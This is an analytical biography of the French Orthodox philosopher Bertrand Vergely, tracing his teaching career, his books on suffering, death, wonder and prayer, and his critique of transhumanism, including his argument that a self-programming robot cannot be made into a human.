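# Bertrand Vergely: career, books and the path to writing on transhumanism

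## Training, teaching posts and public work

Bertrand Vergely, born in 1953, is a French philosopher and Eastern Orthodox thinker. He has taught philosophy in France's preparatory classes, given courses at Sciences Po, and lectured on moral theology at the Institut Saint-Serge, an Orthodox institute in Paris. He has also written a student guide to Descartes, books on suffering, faith and prayer, and regular articles for the press. In debates about technology, he is known as a critic of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing and death. The Zermatt Summit's profile *Bertrand Vergely* describes his book *La Tentation de l'Homme-Dieu* ("The Temptation of the Man-God") as a caution against the "Promethean side" of some advocates of new technologies.

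There are few independent accounts of Vergely's career. Most of the facts come from employers, event hosts and publishers, who had reasons to describe him favourably and little need to give exact dates.

### The philosophy teacher

*Bertrand Vergely*, an author's notice on the French news site Atlantico, describes him as a *normalien*, an *agrégé* in philosophy and a teacher of *khâgne* who also teaches at Saint-Serge and at the Institut d'études politiques de Paris (Sciences Po), a selective university of politics and public affairs. French readers will know his academic standing from the French terms, but other readers need them explained.

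A *normalien* is someone who studied at an école normale supérieure, one of the few highly selective state schools that train teachers and researchers. Atlantico does not specify which one Vergely attended. A man of his age who studied philosophy would in practice have attended either the school in the rue d'Ulm in Paris or the one at Saint-Cloud, since their sister schools at Sèvres and Fontenay-aux-Roses were for women.

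The *agrégation* is the state competitive examination that recruits teachers for lycées and preparatory classes. Each year the ministry sets the number of posts in each subject. Candidates take long written papers and then oral tests, and those who rank high enough get the posts. The University of Caen runs a course for the philosophy examination (UNICAEN, 2026) and refers its candidates to a ministry page about teaching in preparatory classes, lycées and collèges (lower secondary schools). The agrégation tests command of a subject and the ability to teach it. It is separate from a doctorate, which is a research degree, and Caen lists several of its staff as both "docteur" and "agrégé".

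Preparatory classes are post-secondary courses, taught in lycées, for the entrance examinations of the grandes écoles, which are selective schools separate from the ordinary universities. Khâgne is the second year of the literary track. Philosophy is a main subject there, and much of the teaching is devoted to the *dissertation*, a formal essay that analyses a question and argues its way to a position. Many students of the literary écoles normales came from khâgne, passed the agrégation and returned to teach khâgne. Vergely seems to have followed that route, or at least its last two stages.

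The year of Vergely's agrégation, the lycées where he taught, and the dates and subject of his Sciences Po courses are missing from Atlantico's notice and remain unknown. The notice is also undated, but Atlantico probably wrote it in the spring of 2011. Two of its book links are Amazon search links with time codes corresponding to 8 April 2011, and the most recent book it lists came out in 2010. Its present tense ("il enseigne") therefore probably describes 2011. Vergely turned 73 in 2026, well past the normal retirement age for French state teachers, so he has almost certainly stopped teaching in lycées. Whether he still taught at Sciences Po after 2011 is unknown.

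### Saint-Serge

His years at Saint-Serge are easier to follow, because the institute publishes staff lists and timetables. According to the Institut Saint-Serge's *Programme 2022-2023* (2022), the French government put a hillside property near the Buttes-Chaumont park in Paris up for sale after the First World War. A German pastor had built a Lutheran church there around 1850 for German labourers. Metropolitan Evlogy, a Russian bishop, wanted a church and a seminary for the Orthodox whom the 1917 revolution had driven into France. The purchase went through on 18 July 1924, the feast of Saint Sergius of Radonezh. Evlogy saw the date as providential and put the institute, founded in 1925, under the saint's patronage.

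The institute has had more influence than its small size would suggest. In *Institut St. Serge*, the University of Fribourg's St. Nicholas Centre credits the institute's theologians with influencing the French Catholic movement *nouvelle théologie* and, through it, the Second Vatican Council's thinking about the Church. Saint-Serge trains lay people as well as priests. In 2022–23 most of its undergraduate classes were in the late afternoon and evening, which would fit around a daytime post in a lycée.

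Vergely was teaching at the Institut Saint-Serge by 2012, when the staff list in its bulletin, *Nouvelles de Saint-Serge*, gave his post as *maître de conférences*, a rank below professor, in philosophy and moral theology. Ten years later the institute listed him under moral theology alone, and other people taught ancient and Russian philosophy. The later list puts "Dr" before many of his colleagues' names but "agrégé" after his rank, so his standing there rested on the philosophy examination. Atlantico calls him a theologian as well as a philosopher, but its notice lists only qualifications in philosophy.

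His course had two halves, "Morale et éthique" and "La condition corporelle" (the bodily condition), each worth 2 of the 180 credits needed for the degree. Vergely (2023) sets out the plan in *Théologie Morale*. The first half treated ethics as an expression of ascesis (the discipline of prayer, fasting and self-restraint) and of the spiritual life, then covered the Ten Commandments, the fall, death, evil and suffering. The second half covered faith, love and hope, then eros, power, money, virtue and happiness, and ended with "l'histoire face à l'homme divin" (history in the face of the divine man).

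The reading list is largely Orthodox, with works by Paul Evdokimov, Nicolas Berdyaev, Semyon Frank, Christos Yannaras and John Zizioulas, and Olivier Clément's *Questions sur l'homme* as the course booklet. The course addresses technology through medicine, with a book on bioethics by the Catholic moral theologian Xavier Thévenot and a text on abortion by Clément, subtitled "techniques de mort, techniques de vie" (techniques of death, techniques of life).

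A paper Vergely gave in December 2010 helps clarify what he meant by moral theology. He spoke at a Saint-Serge conference on Evdokimov, a lay theologian of the Russian emigration who died in 1970, and his subject was Evdokimov's ethics. His colleague Michel Stavrou reported in the institute's bulletin that, on Vergely's reading, Evdokimov had proposed the only possible Christian morality. This morality starts from the experience of personal transformation in the life of the Church and in ascesis, and cannot be founded on principles, nature or social norms.

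Taken literally, that would rule out the long-standing Catholic appeal to natural law, the idea that reason can work out from human nature how people ought to live. It would also rule out the approach of many Protestants and most secular philosophers, who begin from principles of some kind. Stavrou's sentence may simplify a more careful paper. Vergely kept a place for rules in his teaching, and his course included the Ten Commandments. The claim seems to be that personal change comes first, and that a commandment makes sense only as part of a life in which a person is changing, rather than as a freestanding code.

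Vergely probably stopped teaching his course at the Institut Saint-Serge between the summer of 2023 and the autumn of 2024, though this is an inference from the institute's documents. In its *Appel à candidature* (2024), the dean invited applications by 27 May 2024 to teach moral theology from that September. The advertisement does not mention Vergely, but the undergraduate course ran every other year and was next due in 2024–25, after his classes of 2022–23. By 2025–26, Father Ivan Karageorgiev was teaching the correspondence course with Vergely's old title, "Morale et éthique. La condition corporelle", according to the institute's *Livret FTC ETC 2025 2026* (2026). Vergely kept writing on the subject, publishing the seventeen-page *Qu'est-ce que la théologie morale?* (Vergely, 2024) in *Contacts*, a French journal of Orthodox theology.

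### Deification and the divine-human vocation

The "transformation" in the Evdokimov paper belongs to the old Orthodox doctrine of deification (*theosis* in Greek), which teaches that God calls human beings to share in his own life through grace. In the fourth century, Athanasius of Alexandria wrote that God became man so that man might become god, a formula Orthodox writers still repeat. Gregory Palamas, a fourteenth-century monk and bishop, addressed the worry that this makes creatures rivals of their creator. He taught that human beings can share God's energies, the activity through which God makes himself present and gives himself, but not God's essence, what God is in himself. Saint-Serge did much to revive this thinking. Cyprien Kern, who taught there from 1936, wrote his doctoral thesis on Palamas's account of the human being, and Boris Bobrinskoy, a student in those years, remembered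 it in the institute's bulletin as a revelation.

Vergely uses the phrase "divine-human vocation" for the human calling to go beyond the merely human with God, on the model of Christ, in whom Christians hold that divine and human natures are united. The growth is real, and a person has to work at it through prayer and ascesis, but it is a gift from God that nobody can manufacture. The man-God of his book title is the opposite figure, a human being who tries to become a god by human power. An Orthodox critic in this line also wants people to exceed their present condition, so he cannot object to transhumanists simply for wanting that. He has to object to their means and to the kind of life those means lead to.

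### Lectures and a student guide

Vergely also gave a public lecture, "What's philosophy?", on 29 September 2014. It was the first of the "Port-Royal Mondays" organised by the website Orthodoxie.com. Jivko Panev's *What's philosophy?* reproduces the opening, in which Vergely says he is "very proud, very honored, and very happy" to launch a series on philosophy and its relationship to theology. Only subscribers to the site can access the rest.

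Orthodoxie.com's index, *Port-Royal Mondays with Bertrand Vergely*, lists six series. The *First series* was on philosophy and religion, the second was called "From absurdity to grace", and the other four were on ethics. The programme in *Bertrand Vergely’s third series of conferences* has 33 lectures, including "Atheism", "Suffering", "Death", "Prayer", "Power", "Beauty" and three on the law and the Ten Commandments. None of the 33 titles mentions technology. In the *fourth cycle*, from 2016, he returned to the same themes through texts, starting with the prologue of John's Gospel and the Book of Genesis. The *sixth cycle* opened in September 2018 with the question "Do we need God to be moral?" and went on to salvation, the Trinity and the icon.

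The syllabus in Saint-Serge's 2024 advertisement covers Christ and morality, the Spirit and morality, values, suffering, death, eros, money, art, truth, freedom and beauty. Nearly all of these topics appear in Vergely's third series, so the advertisement probably describes his course. This strengthens the case that the institute was looking for his successor.

The overlap is less surprising given that Panev, a co-founder of Orthodoxie.com, was also president of Saint-Serge in 2022–23. Stavrou, who summarised the Evdokimov paper, later became dean of the institute and had earlier run the editorial meetings of *Contacts*. Vergely's Orthodox work circulated among people who taught alongside him, so their records are good evidence of what he taught and when, but poor evidence of how theologians elsewhere received it.

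*Descartes ou l'héroïsme de la modernité* ("Descartes, or the heroism of modernity") is a 63-page guide with a glossary and an index, published in 2008 by the Toulouse publisher Milan in its pocket series Les Essentiels. According to the catalogue summary, Vergely set out to correct the caricature of Descartes as a rationalist who analyses and classifies everything so as to control it by reason. In Vergely's account, Descartes never had this "Cartesian spirit" and sought wisdom rather than "science" in the modern sense. He wanted to conduct his thoughts well in order to conduct his life well, and he preferred that task to reforming the world.

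The *Discourse on the Method* supports this well, since Descartes resolves there to change his desires sooner than the order of the world. But a passage in the sixth part is harder for Vergely. Descartes hopes for a practical knowledge that would make human beings "like masters and possessors of nature", and he expects it to yield a medicine that might free them from countless illnesses and perhaps even from the weakness of old age. A present-day transhumanist could endorse that hope. Critics of modern technology often start from these lines and blame Descartes for what followed. Judging by the summary, Vergely did not do this in 2008. His title presents modernity as heroic, and he treated Descartes, its founding philosopher, as a teacher of how to live.

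### Press and broadcasting

Vergely continued his public work after another teacher took over the Saint-Serge course. The site that Panev co-founded reported that in December 2025 Carol Saba hosted him on "L'orthodoxie, ici et maintenant", a monthly programme on the Catholic television channel KTO, for an episode about the search for a true, spiritual morality "qui libère" (that sets free). In October 2026 the same site was inviting readers to watch another of his lectures, "Parabole et transcendance".

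Most of his output for a general audience, though, has gone to Atlantico, which describes itself as a liberal-conservative general-interest outlet that interprets the news through a network of experts. In June 2026 Atlantico listed 274 articles under his name. If he began in the spring of 2011, when the notice seems to date from, that is about eighteen a year. The total probably mixes his own essays with answers to an editor's questions, because Atlantico often publishes written interviews with its contributors. Even so, he has appeared there about as often as a columnist would, and has reached readers who would never have come across a course in Orthodox moral theology.

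## Books on suffering, wonder, faith and prayer

Vergely's books have readers outside philosophy and theology. Nantes University holds one copy of his *La souffrance* (1997) under psychology in its humanities library and another in its health library. The subtitle, *recherche du sens perdu* ("search for lost meaning"), adapts Proust's *À la recherche du temps perdu*. Vergely asks whether anyone facing a suffering person can still say that life has meaning.

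### Suffering

The table of contents and publisher's summary of the 2011 printing of *La souffrance* outline its argument. In the past, people protected the meaning of life by explaining suffering as a sign, a lesson or a road to salvation. The second part of the book covers the harm this did, with chapters on "la pédagogie de la douleur" (teaching through pain) and on the "hells" of salvation through suffering. Modern thinkers, out of respect for the victims, refuse to excuse suffering and conclude that life is absurd. The third part covers the harm that this view also causes. Vergely then proposes a third position, that life, rather than suffering, gives meaning to life "et éventuellement à la souffrance" (and possibly to suffering).

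If a woman starts a charity after her child dies, Vergely can say that her attachment to life produced the charity and that the death is still just as bad. This differs from the old view, that the death happened so that the charity could exist, and from the modern view, that the death shows nothing makes sense.

Emmanuel Levinas's 1982 essay "La souffrance inutile" ("Useless suffering") set the standard for judging whether a view such as Vergely's justifies suffering. In it, Levinas traced all immorality to the justification of a neighbour's pain. Vergely mostly avoids such justification, because he denies that suffering is *for* anything. The weak point is the word "éventuellement" ("possibly"). If some suffering can acquire meaning, someone has to judge which. A sufferer may say that her own pain has meaning, but a priest or doctor who says it for her is again teaching through pain. The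 summary also concludes that because suffering exists, life must have all the more meaning. This is admirable as a resolution but fails as an argument, because needing life to have meaning is no evidence that it does.

In January 2020, Vergely gave a lecture at the Institut catholique de Paris, at a conference on whether God still heals. Pierre Emalieu's *Un tournant anthropologique du rapport au corps et au corps souffrant* reports that he distinguished suffering from pain. For Vergely, to suffer is to undergo pain and become its slave, so the problem of suffering is how to pass from slavery to freedom. He also distinguished relief from healing, since a person can hurt and still be in good health. He described healing as reconciliation with oneself, others, the world and God.

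Some of this is useful, because patients do distinguish between having a pain and being at its mercy, and a doctor who removes the pain may leave much unhealed. But Vergely also said, in Emalieu's account, that all the world's suffering comes from people's failure to realise that they exist. That is hard to accept, even if suffering is redefined as subjection. People who know full well that they exist are still at the mercy of torturers and untreated cancers, and severe pain can destroy the attention that Vergely prescribes. He praised the suffering that comes with waiting as beneficial, because a person who gives up impatience finds rest and discovers that he is a child of God. That holds for ordinary delay, but it would become the old justification of suffering if applied to someone waiting for morphine, and Vergely sets no such limit in the report of the lecture.

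### Death

The title of *La Mort interdite* ("Forbidden death"), which Lattès published in 2001, matches a phrase the historian Philippe Ariès used in the 1970s for a society that moves dying into hospitals and hides its grief. Vergely's complaint is more philosophical. Jean-Jacques Lavoie (2002) summarised it in *VERGELY, Bertrand, La mort interdite*, a review for the Quebec journal *Frontières*. In his summary, contemporary materialism has blurred the difference between life and death through three old ideas: that life is really death, since ageing eats us from within; that death is therefore really life; or that the two are a pair that keeps the universe forever renewing itself. All three take away death's mystery, and Vergely calls the result a "dictature du tragique" (dictatorship of the tragic).

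Vergely uses the example of speed to show how people can avoid death while seeming to court it. Someone who drives dangerously for the thrill treats death as part of a game that makes existence more intoxicating, and no longer as the end of life. Lavoie found these remarks on playing with death interesting. He was less enthusiastic about the polemics against the atheist philosophers André Comte-Sponville and Michel Onfray, and about the pages on suicide, euthanasia and abortion, where he thought questioning turned quickly into condemnation.

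Vergely then draws on Plato and the Christian tradition to argue that the soul is real and distinct from the body. The sight of a corpse seems to count against this, so he ends that part with a long reflection on corpses and on the Shoah, which he calls the "cadavérisation" of the world. The book closes with a plea for Christian salvation and a return to funeral rites.

A materialist has a good reply to the opening diagnosis. Epicurus, whose ideas underlie much materialist thinking about death, did not blur life and death. He held that death is absent while we exist, and that we no longer exist when it comes. Vergely could answer that Epicurus also removes the mystery, by making death nothing to us. But his objection would then be to the loss of mystery, and he would have to use his case for the soul to show that there was a mystery to lose. Lavoie thought the whole book resembled an essay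 written too fast, without a real introduction or conclusion, on subjects that called for detailed discussion.

Vergely's account of the body had changed by 2020, at least in emphasis. In the Paris lecture he described the body as a principle that unites a person with himself and with the world, and as a "place of passage", referring to the Christian Passover from death to resurrection. This view suits an Orthodox thinker better than the Platonic idea of the soul does, because Christians hope for the resurrection of the body as well as the survival of the soul.

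### God and evil

Presses de la Renaissance first published *Le Silence de Dieu* in 2006. The publisher's description of the paperback, Vergely (2017), gives only the book's starting point and one line of its answer. The book starts from Ivan Karamazov, who in Dostoevsky's novel tells his brother about tortured children and says that no future harmony could be worth their tears. The question is how God, if he exists, can tolerate this. Vergely follows it through Augustine, Voltaire, Nietzsche, Camus and Primo Levi, and answers that "living is the answer to evil", rather than understanding it.

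This fits the 1997 book. Anyone who explains why God allows a child to be tortured has found a reason for it, and Vergely refuses to look for one, so Ivan's question stays open. Camus shows the difficulty in *The Plague*, where Dr Rieux, who does not believe in God, answers evil by treating the sick. If living is the answer, Rieux already has it without faith. Vergely could reply that Rieux's devotion rests on a trust in life that atheism cannot account for, but that argument is about where trust comes from and would not explain God's silence.

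### Wonder

Vergely had written three books on suffering, death and evil before he published *Retour à l'émerveillement* ("Return to wonder") in 2010, which makes his praise of wonder harder to dismiss as naive. The philosopher and broadcaster Raphaël Enthoven mentioned the book in an interview with La Réserve Magazine while discussing how children see. Enthoven defined astonishment as looking at a familiar thing as if for the first time. An adult does this deliberately, but a child has no choice because the thing really is new to them.

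Five years later, Vergely gave his own version of the difference between wonder and naivety in an interview with Fernand Schwarz (2015), *Pour éviter le pire, la pensée relationnelle*. The interview was about another of his books, *Deviens qui tu es* ("Become who you are"), on the Greek philosophers. He said that human beings first enter an intelligence that serves the ego, and then have to leave it. Following Henri Bergson, he called this first kind technical. He also called it "predatory", because it masters things by bringing them under the ego's control, but we need it to survive. The second kind is intuitive and receives what comes "from above". Wonder belongs to this second stage, so an adult who wonders has already learned to calculate and to control, while a naive person has yet to learn.

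In the 2020 lecture, Vergely said that a person who wonders stops and plunges into the "pure fact of existence", the first gift by which there is anything at all. That person becomes aware of existing and feels in communion with other people and the world. In the interview he described a progression from beauty to morality and metaphysics. He said that we feel well among beautiful things, good people and luminous thoughts, and that this feeling is our first evidence of a deeper reality. He told Schwarz that the Greeks called science contemplation and used it to conduct their lives, whereas since Galileo people have used it to gain power over nature.

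This history is too simple. Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons gave nobody power over the planet, and many scientists work for the pleasure of understanding. Aristotle also supports Vergely only in part. He agreed that philosophy begins in wonder, but he expected the wonder to end once the philosopher found the cause. Vergely's wonder doesn't end, because he wonders that anything exists at all, and no discovery within the world explains that.

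Ludwig Wittgenstein described the same experience but drew a harsher conclusion. In his 1929 lecture on ethics, he said that he sometimes wondered at the existence of the world, but that it was nonsense to say so because he could not imagine the world not existing. On this view, wonder is a state of mind, perhaps a precious one, that gives no information. Vergely's best defence is that not all knowledge is information. Someone who has lived with a painting for years knows it better than a visitor who has memorised the catalogue entry. This defends wonder as attention, but it does not by itself support the claim that what we attend to is a gift, which implies a giver.

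### Faith and prayer

Vergely had already linked wonder to religion in the title of *La Foi ou la nostalgie de l'admirable* ("Faith, or nostalgia for the admirable"), from the early 2000s. "Admirable" and "émerveillement" both go back to the Latin *mirari*, to wonder at. Nostalgia implies that we once knew the thing we miss, and in 2015 Vergely similarly told Schwarz that people who stay in the primary, predatory intelligence are in exile, and that the Bible describes this exile. On this account, faith is closer to homesickness than to accepting a theory, though a sceptic will point out that people can be homesick for places that never existed.

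In a public dialogue with Comte-Sponville, Vergely argued that God is not a cultural invention of the West. If that were so, he said, only Westerners would bow before a higher power, but people in every civilisation have done so. This works against the narrow claim about the West but does little against the broader view that people everywhere invent gods because they share the same fear of death and the same habit of seeing intentions behind events.

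Vergely also has to explain why the higher powers of different civilisations have little in common, and he does so with Palamas's doctrine of the divine energies. On his account, the sea has one energy and the mountain another, and something divine expresses itself behind both, though neither is God. The Greek gods were names for such forces. His example is Henri Le Saux, a French Benedictine who went to India to convert the Indians and, as Vergely tells it, converted to Hinduism himself after finding in Shiva a blazing, purifying light. But Le Saux remained a Catholic monk and priest until his death in 1973, and struggled to hold the two traditions together. Vergely is also loose with the theology when he speaks in the interview of energies "created and uncreated", since Palamas's whole dispute with his opponents was over his claim that the energies are uncreated. He may simply have been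 speaking quickly.

Vergely is surprisingly cautious about what a believer can claim. He called it "terribly violent" to say "I know God". In his view, we see God through something else, as through an icon.

That caution helps to explain how a philosopher can pray, the subject of *Prier, une philosophie* ("Praying, a philosophy", 2017). Vergely holds the older view that philosophy is more than proving propositions; it is a practice, a way of entering reality and living in it. He told Schwarz that its model is the monastery. For him, reason includes receiving as well as mastering, so someone who stops, waits and attends to existence as a gift is still doing philosophy, and is already close to prayer. Simone Weil made much the same connection in the 1940s, when she identified prayer with attention in its purest form.

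Comte-Sponville would accept more of this than one might expect. In *L'Esprit de l'athéisme* (2006) he defends a spirituality without God and describes feeling peace and unity while walking through a forest at night. He and Vergely can agree about silence, attention and the limits of calculation. But prayer, unlike contemplation, is speech to someone, and they disagree about whether anyone is there to address. A secular philosopher would also ask how Vergely can distinguish something received "from above" from something he wished for. Vergely could point to results such as patience, humility and freedom from the ego, as Christian spiritual writers have long done. But meditation without God may produce the same results, so they cannot settle the question.

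Vergely's broadest answer to secular thinkers is that they are religious too. He told Schwarz that the French Republic made itself a religion while denying it, and that the socialists did the same. In his view, no society holds together by self-interest alone, and if people stopped believing in France there would be no France. He compared a purely contractual society to a family in which the parents no longer ask the children to say hello, only to turn up for meals on time. His point about trust is a good one, but he stretches the word "religion" too far. Believing in France means taking part in something that exists because people take part in it, and Vergely does not think that God exists in that way.

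In May 2019 Vergely returned to his 1997 claim that life gives meaning to life. In *Notre vie a un sens !*, Vergely (2019) looks for that meaning beyond material consumption, in what the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin calls "la vie derrière la vie" (the life behind life), which philosophers have named Substance, First Cause or God. He holds that we discover there is meaning somewhere by feeling joy and feeling alive. He objects to Rimbaud's line that true life is absent, and describes life as a promise, a decision to give someone something and to keep giving it always.

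The reviewer wondered whether Vergely's reasoning was circular, like that of the doctors in Molière who explain that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Vergely could answer that he is describing an experience and doesn't need to explain it, but then other people's experience counts too. The review opens with the 10,524 people who killed themselves in France in 2017. If joy is evidence that life has meaning, despair seems to be evidence that it has none, and Vergely needs a reason to trust joy over despair. He does take unbelievers seriously. He quotes Raymond Polin, an agnostic philosopher who found life meaningful, and grants that people can live very well without God, and "even better", though those last words are so unlike him that he may be stating his opponents' view.

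### A morality that sets free

Going by the title on Panev's site, the KTO episode of December 2025 was about a true, spiritual and liberating morality. Vergely had been working towards each part of that description for years. In 2020 he described suffering as slavery and wanted healing to set people free. His spiritual morality is the one he found in Evdokimov, which begins with personal transformation. As for true morality, he had told Schwarz that what pleases, what everyone does and what works are false guides. He said that something can succeed and still be unjust, so we should judge by principles and not by consequences.

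That seems to conflict with his paper on Evdokimov, in which he said that Christian morality cannot rest on principles. The two statements are compatible if "principle" in the interview means the source of a thing, the being it comes from, rather than a rule. His use of the word beside "ontological" suggests this reading. But a principle in this sense gives less guidance than a rule to a reader who wants to know what to do.

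The difficulty is sharper in a text he wrote a month before the broadcast. In *Le genre*, Vergely (2025) calls gender theory militant and says it fights five things, starting with nature, because it treats sex as a product of culture. That is a fair account of Judith Butler, who argued in *Gender Trouble* that sex itself is a product of gender norms, but a poor one of the many feminists who accept biological sex and argue only about the roles societies attach to it. Vergely then discusses the failure of the answers given so far and what Orthodoxy can add. If he still holds the view he found in Evdokimov, he cannot simply reply that nature settles the matter.

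In January 2022, after a survey in which 75% of French respondents said the country had lost its moral compass, Atlantico's *75% des Français estiment que le pays a perdu sa boussole morale* (2022) brought together Vergely, the philosopher Chantal Delsol and the political scientist Luc Rouban to discuss how to find it again. A morality that begins with prayer and personal change gives believers an obvious answer, but it is harder to see what it offers a country where most people do not pray and still have to agree on laws about euthanasia, abortion and the family.

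## How he came to write on transhumanism and technology

*La tentation de l'homme-Dieu* seems to be Vergely's first book on transhumanism. It probably came out around 2015, though the edition with a firm date is a 152-page paperback that Le Passeur published on 12 September 2024. Vergely has left no known account of why he wrote it, so any explanation is a guess based on the order of his books. He had already attacked modern ways of avoiding death in *La Mort interdite*, and a movement that hoped to get rid of death altogether would have been a natural one to criticize next.

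Judging by Le Passeur's summary, transhumanism is only one of the targets of *La tentation de l'homme-Dieu* (Vergely, 2024). The book attacks a fantasy that Vergely thinks is gaining ground, "le désir d'être sans limite" (the desire to be without limits). He finds it in politics too, and warns that respect for democracy need not mean giving in to the "demons" of equality and security. He also questions the promise to end death and augment the individual. He asks, plainly expecting the answer no, whether people will be freer as a "corps perpétuel" (perpetual body), more alive once natural birth and sexual difference have gone, or happier in a riskless world of "réussite pour tous" (success for all).

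The question about birth and sexual difference, which seems out of place in a book about technology, may point to what prompted Vergely to write it. France legalized same-sex marriage in 2013 under the slogan "le mariage pour tous" (marriage for all), after a bitter public argument about parenthood and the difference between the sexes. If the book dates from 2015, Vergely wrote it soon after that argument. He may already have seen the new family law and the new technology as two cases of the same refusal of limits, as he certainly did ten years later.

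### The man-God and Prometheus

The title reverses "God-man", a name Orthodox theologians use for Christ. In Dostoevsky's *Demons*, Kirillov, who plans to kill himself to prove that he is free of fear, announces the coming of the man-god. His listener asks whether he means the God-man, and Kirillov insists that the two are different. Russian religious thinkers emphasized this contrast, among them Sergei Bulgakov, who taught at Saint-Serge in its first decades.

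Other Orthodox critics of transhumanism use the same pair of words. Gallaher begins *Godmanhood vs Mangodhood* with the sentence "Transhumanism is Satanic" and adds that he means it literally. Vergely uses a milder word, "temptation", and so concedes that transhumanism offers something people have reason to want. The serpent in Genesis tempts Adam and Eve with the promise that they will be like gods.

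The "Homme-Dieu" of the title is also an ordinary French name for Christ. The philosopher Luc Ferry had used it in the title of his 1996 book, *L'Homme-Dieu ou le sens de la vie*, which argued that modern people had come to find the sacred in human beings themselves. Vergely may have had Ferry in mind. Ferry later wrote about transhumanism too, with much more sympathy than Vergely.

The Zermatt Summit's phrase "Promethean side" refers to Prometheus, who in Greek myth stole fire from the gods and gave it to human beings. Zeus had him chained to a rock, where an eagle ate his liver every day. In Aeschylus's play he also taught people numbers, writing and medicine, and stopped them from foreseeing their deaths by planting blind hopes in them.

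The blind hopes in the Prometheus myth suit Vergely's case very well, but the rest of the myth doesn't, because Prometheus was already a god, with no need to become one, and he stole for the benefit of others. A transhumanist can accept the comparison with pride. By 2014 it was common enough for a French student, Crozatier, to build a thesis on it, *Transhumanisme et héritage prométhéen*.

The Summit also presented Vergely's criticism as aimed at fewer people. Le Passeur writes of the fantasies of "l'homme occidental" (Western man), a group that includes nearly everyone likely to buy the book, whereas the Summit describes Vergely as warning against "certain" enthusiasts. Christopher Wasserman, a businessman, chairs the foundation behind the Summit, and a priest sits on its board. A warning about some people's excesses would have been easier for such a host to use than a criticism of Western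 civilisation as a whole.

### Other Christian critics

Around 2015, transhumanism was moving from specialist circles into the French press. Google had made the American inventor Ray Kurzweil a director of engineering in 2012 and founded Calico, a company that studies ageing, in 2013. Guillebaud (2017), a French journalist and essayist, wrote that such "techno-prophets" had given transhumanism influence and almost unlimited means. He preferred to call it an ideology that proposes to give up the human condition, with its limits and frailties. By January 2018, the philosopher Stanislas Deprez described the idea as fashionable. In *Humain, transhumain*, Deprez (2018) remarked that few people had heard of it some years before, and that nobody could now be unaware that Google wanted to "kill death".

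Vergely was not the only Christian author to criticize transhumanism. In 2015 the Catholic publisher Salvator published Franck Damour's *La tentation transhumaniste* ("The transhumanist temptation"), which has nearly the same title as Vergely's book. In the Italian translation, *La tentazione transumanista*, Damour (2019) dedicates the book to "Olivier Clément, humanist". Vergely had assigned a book by Clément for his course at Saint-Serge, so both critics had read him.

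Damour and Vergely seem to have framed the subject differently, though. Damour's introduction is titled "They lived like gods", after the Greek poet Hesiod's description of the golden age. His first two chapters treat transhumanism as a utopia, with an "autopsy" of it and then an account of it as a utopia of our time, and his last is about rethinking humanism. Someone who treats transhumanism as a utopia can ask what people lack that makes them dream of it, which is a question for historians as much as for theologians. Together the two books make it unlikely that Vergely came to the subject through a private conversion, since Christian writers around him were already worrying about it, but neither book is evidence that one man influenced the other.

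### From temptation to illusion

A second book, *Transhumanisme : la grande illusion* ("Transhumanism: the great illusion"), is attributed to Vergely. No publisher's or library record found so far confirms its title, date or contents, so it can't be used to trace how his view changed. If the title is right, the second book makes a different accusation from the first. Calling something a temptation warns people against wanting it, which makes most sense if they might get it, while calling it an illusion means that nobody can deliver what it promises. A critic may hold both views, for instance that technology can prolong life but can't give the fullness people hope for from a longer one. He then has to say which promises are wicked and which are merely false, and show different evidence for each.

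By 2023 Vergely was using the language of becoming a god approvingly. On 28 March that year, Originel Antoni published *Devenir un dieu parmi les hommes* ("Becoming a god among men"), a book of conversations (Vergely and Chalbos, 2023). The title recalls Epicurus, who promised a student that he would live like a god among men if he practised philosophy. The publisher's notice quotes a speaker who listens freely to "ce qui me dépasse" (what exceeds me). This willingness to listen distinguishes the speaker from the man-God, who listens to nobody. Vergely used the verb *dépasser* again two years later, when he argued about robots.

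### The robot in the gender lecture

Vergely's most recent known statement about technology is in *À propos du genre* (2025), his text on gender theory. He gave it as a lecture on 15 November 2025, and the Orthodox archdiocese of Russian tradition in Western Europe published it on its site, archeveche.eu. He first mentions technology when discussing limits, the last of the five things he says the theory opposes. He describes the theory as an attempt to erase the differences between human and animal, human and machine, and real and virtual, and says it shares the Californian motto "No limit".

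He then looks for the origin of the idea that people can invent human beings. He quotes Sartre's claim that man creates man, and cites Giuseppe Arcimboldo, the sixteenth-century painter whose arrangements of fruit, flowers and vegetables look like faces from a distance. Vergely finds the trick brilliant but troubling, because it suggests that something human can come from what is not human, and the human face vanishes in the process. The ambition does not surprise him, since he believes human beings have a divine vocation and so try to go beyond themselves. But he writes that whoever tries this without God "est condamné à se fracasser" (is bound to be shattered).

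Vergely next says that transhumanists are naive to think they can make a man out of a robot, provided it is capable of "auto-programmation" (self-programming) and empathy. He argues that these two criteria are too few because a man is made "avec toute la vie" (with the whole of life). He takes the biblical teaching that God created man in his own image as a reminder that "seul ce qui dépasse l'homme permet de créer l'homme" (only what exceeds man makes it possible to create man). In his view, those who try to make a man from what does not exceed him kill him. He then draws a parallel with changing sex, saying that a feeling, hormones and an operation cannot make a woman, a claim that trans people and many philosophers dispute.

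These few sentences contain two arguments, and only one of them needs God.

Anybody can make the argument from "the whole of life". A person has a body that gets hungry and ill, a childhood, parents, a language learned from other people, and the knowledge that he will die. A machine that rewrites its own program and responds kindly to distress may have none of these. The two criteria also leave out too many human beings. A newborn baby can't reprogram itself, and some adults feel little or no empathy, yet nobody doubts that they are human. Vergely doesn't make this last point, but it is the best reading of his remark that the robot-makers "kill" man. The remark is literally false, but if people came to define humanity by a short list of abilities, those who lacked them could be in real danger.

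But this argument shows only that being human takes more than two criteria, not that nobody could ever build a human being. If engineers gave a robot a vulnerable body and raised it in a family for twenty years, Vergely would still refuse to call it a man. To justify this, he needs his second argument, that only what exceeds man can create man.

Without God this premise is hard to defend. Descartes held a weaker version in the *Meditations*, that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, and used it to prove that God exists. Vergely requires the cause to contain more than its effect. Parents are a difficulty for him, because they produce human beings without being more than human, though he can reply that they pass life on and do not create it. Evolution is a harder objection for him to answer. On the standard biological account, human beings descend from simpler animals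 by a mindless process, so what came before us did not have to be greater than us. Many believers say that God works through evolution, but an unbeliever has no reason to accept the premise.

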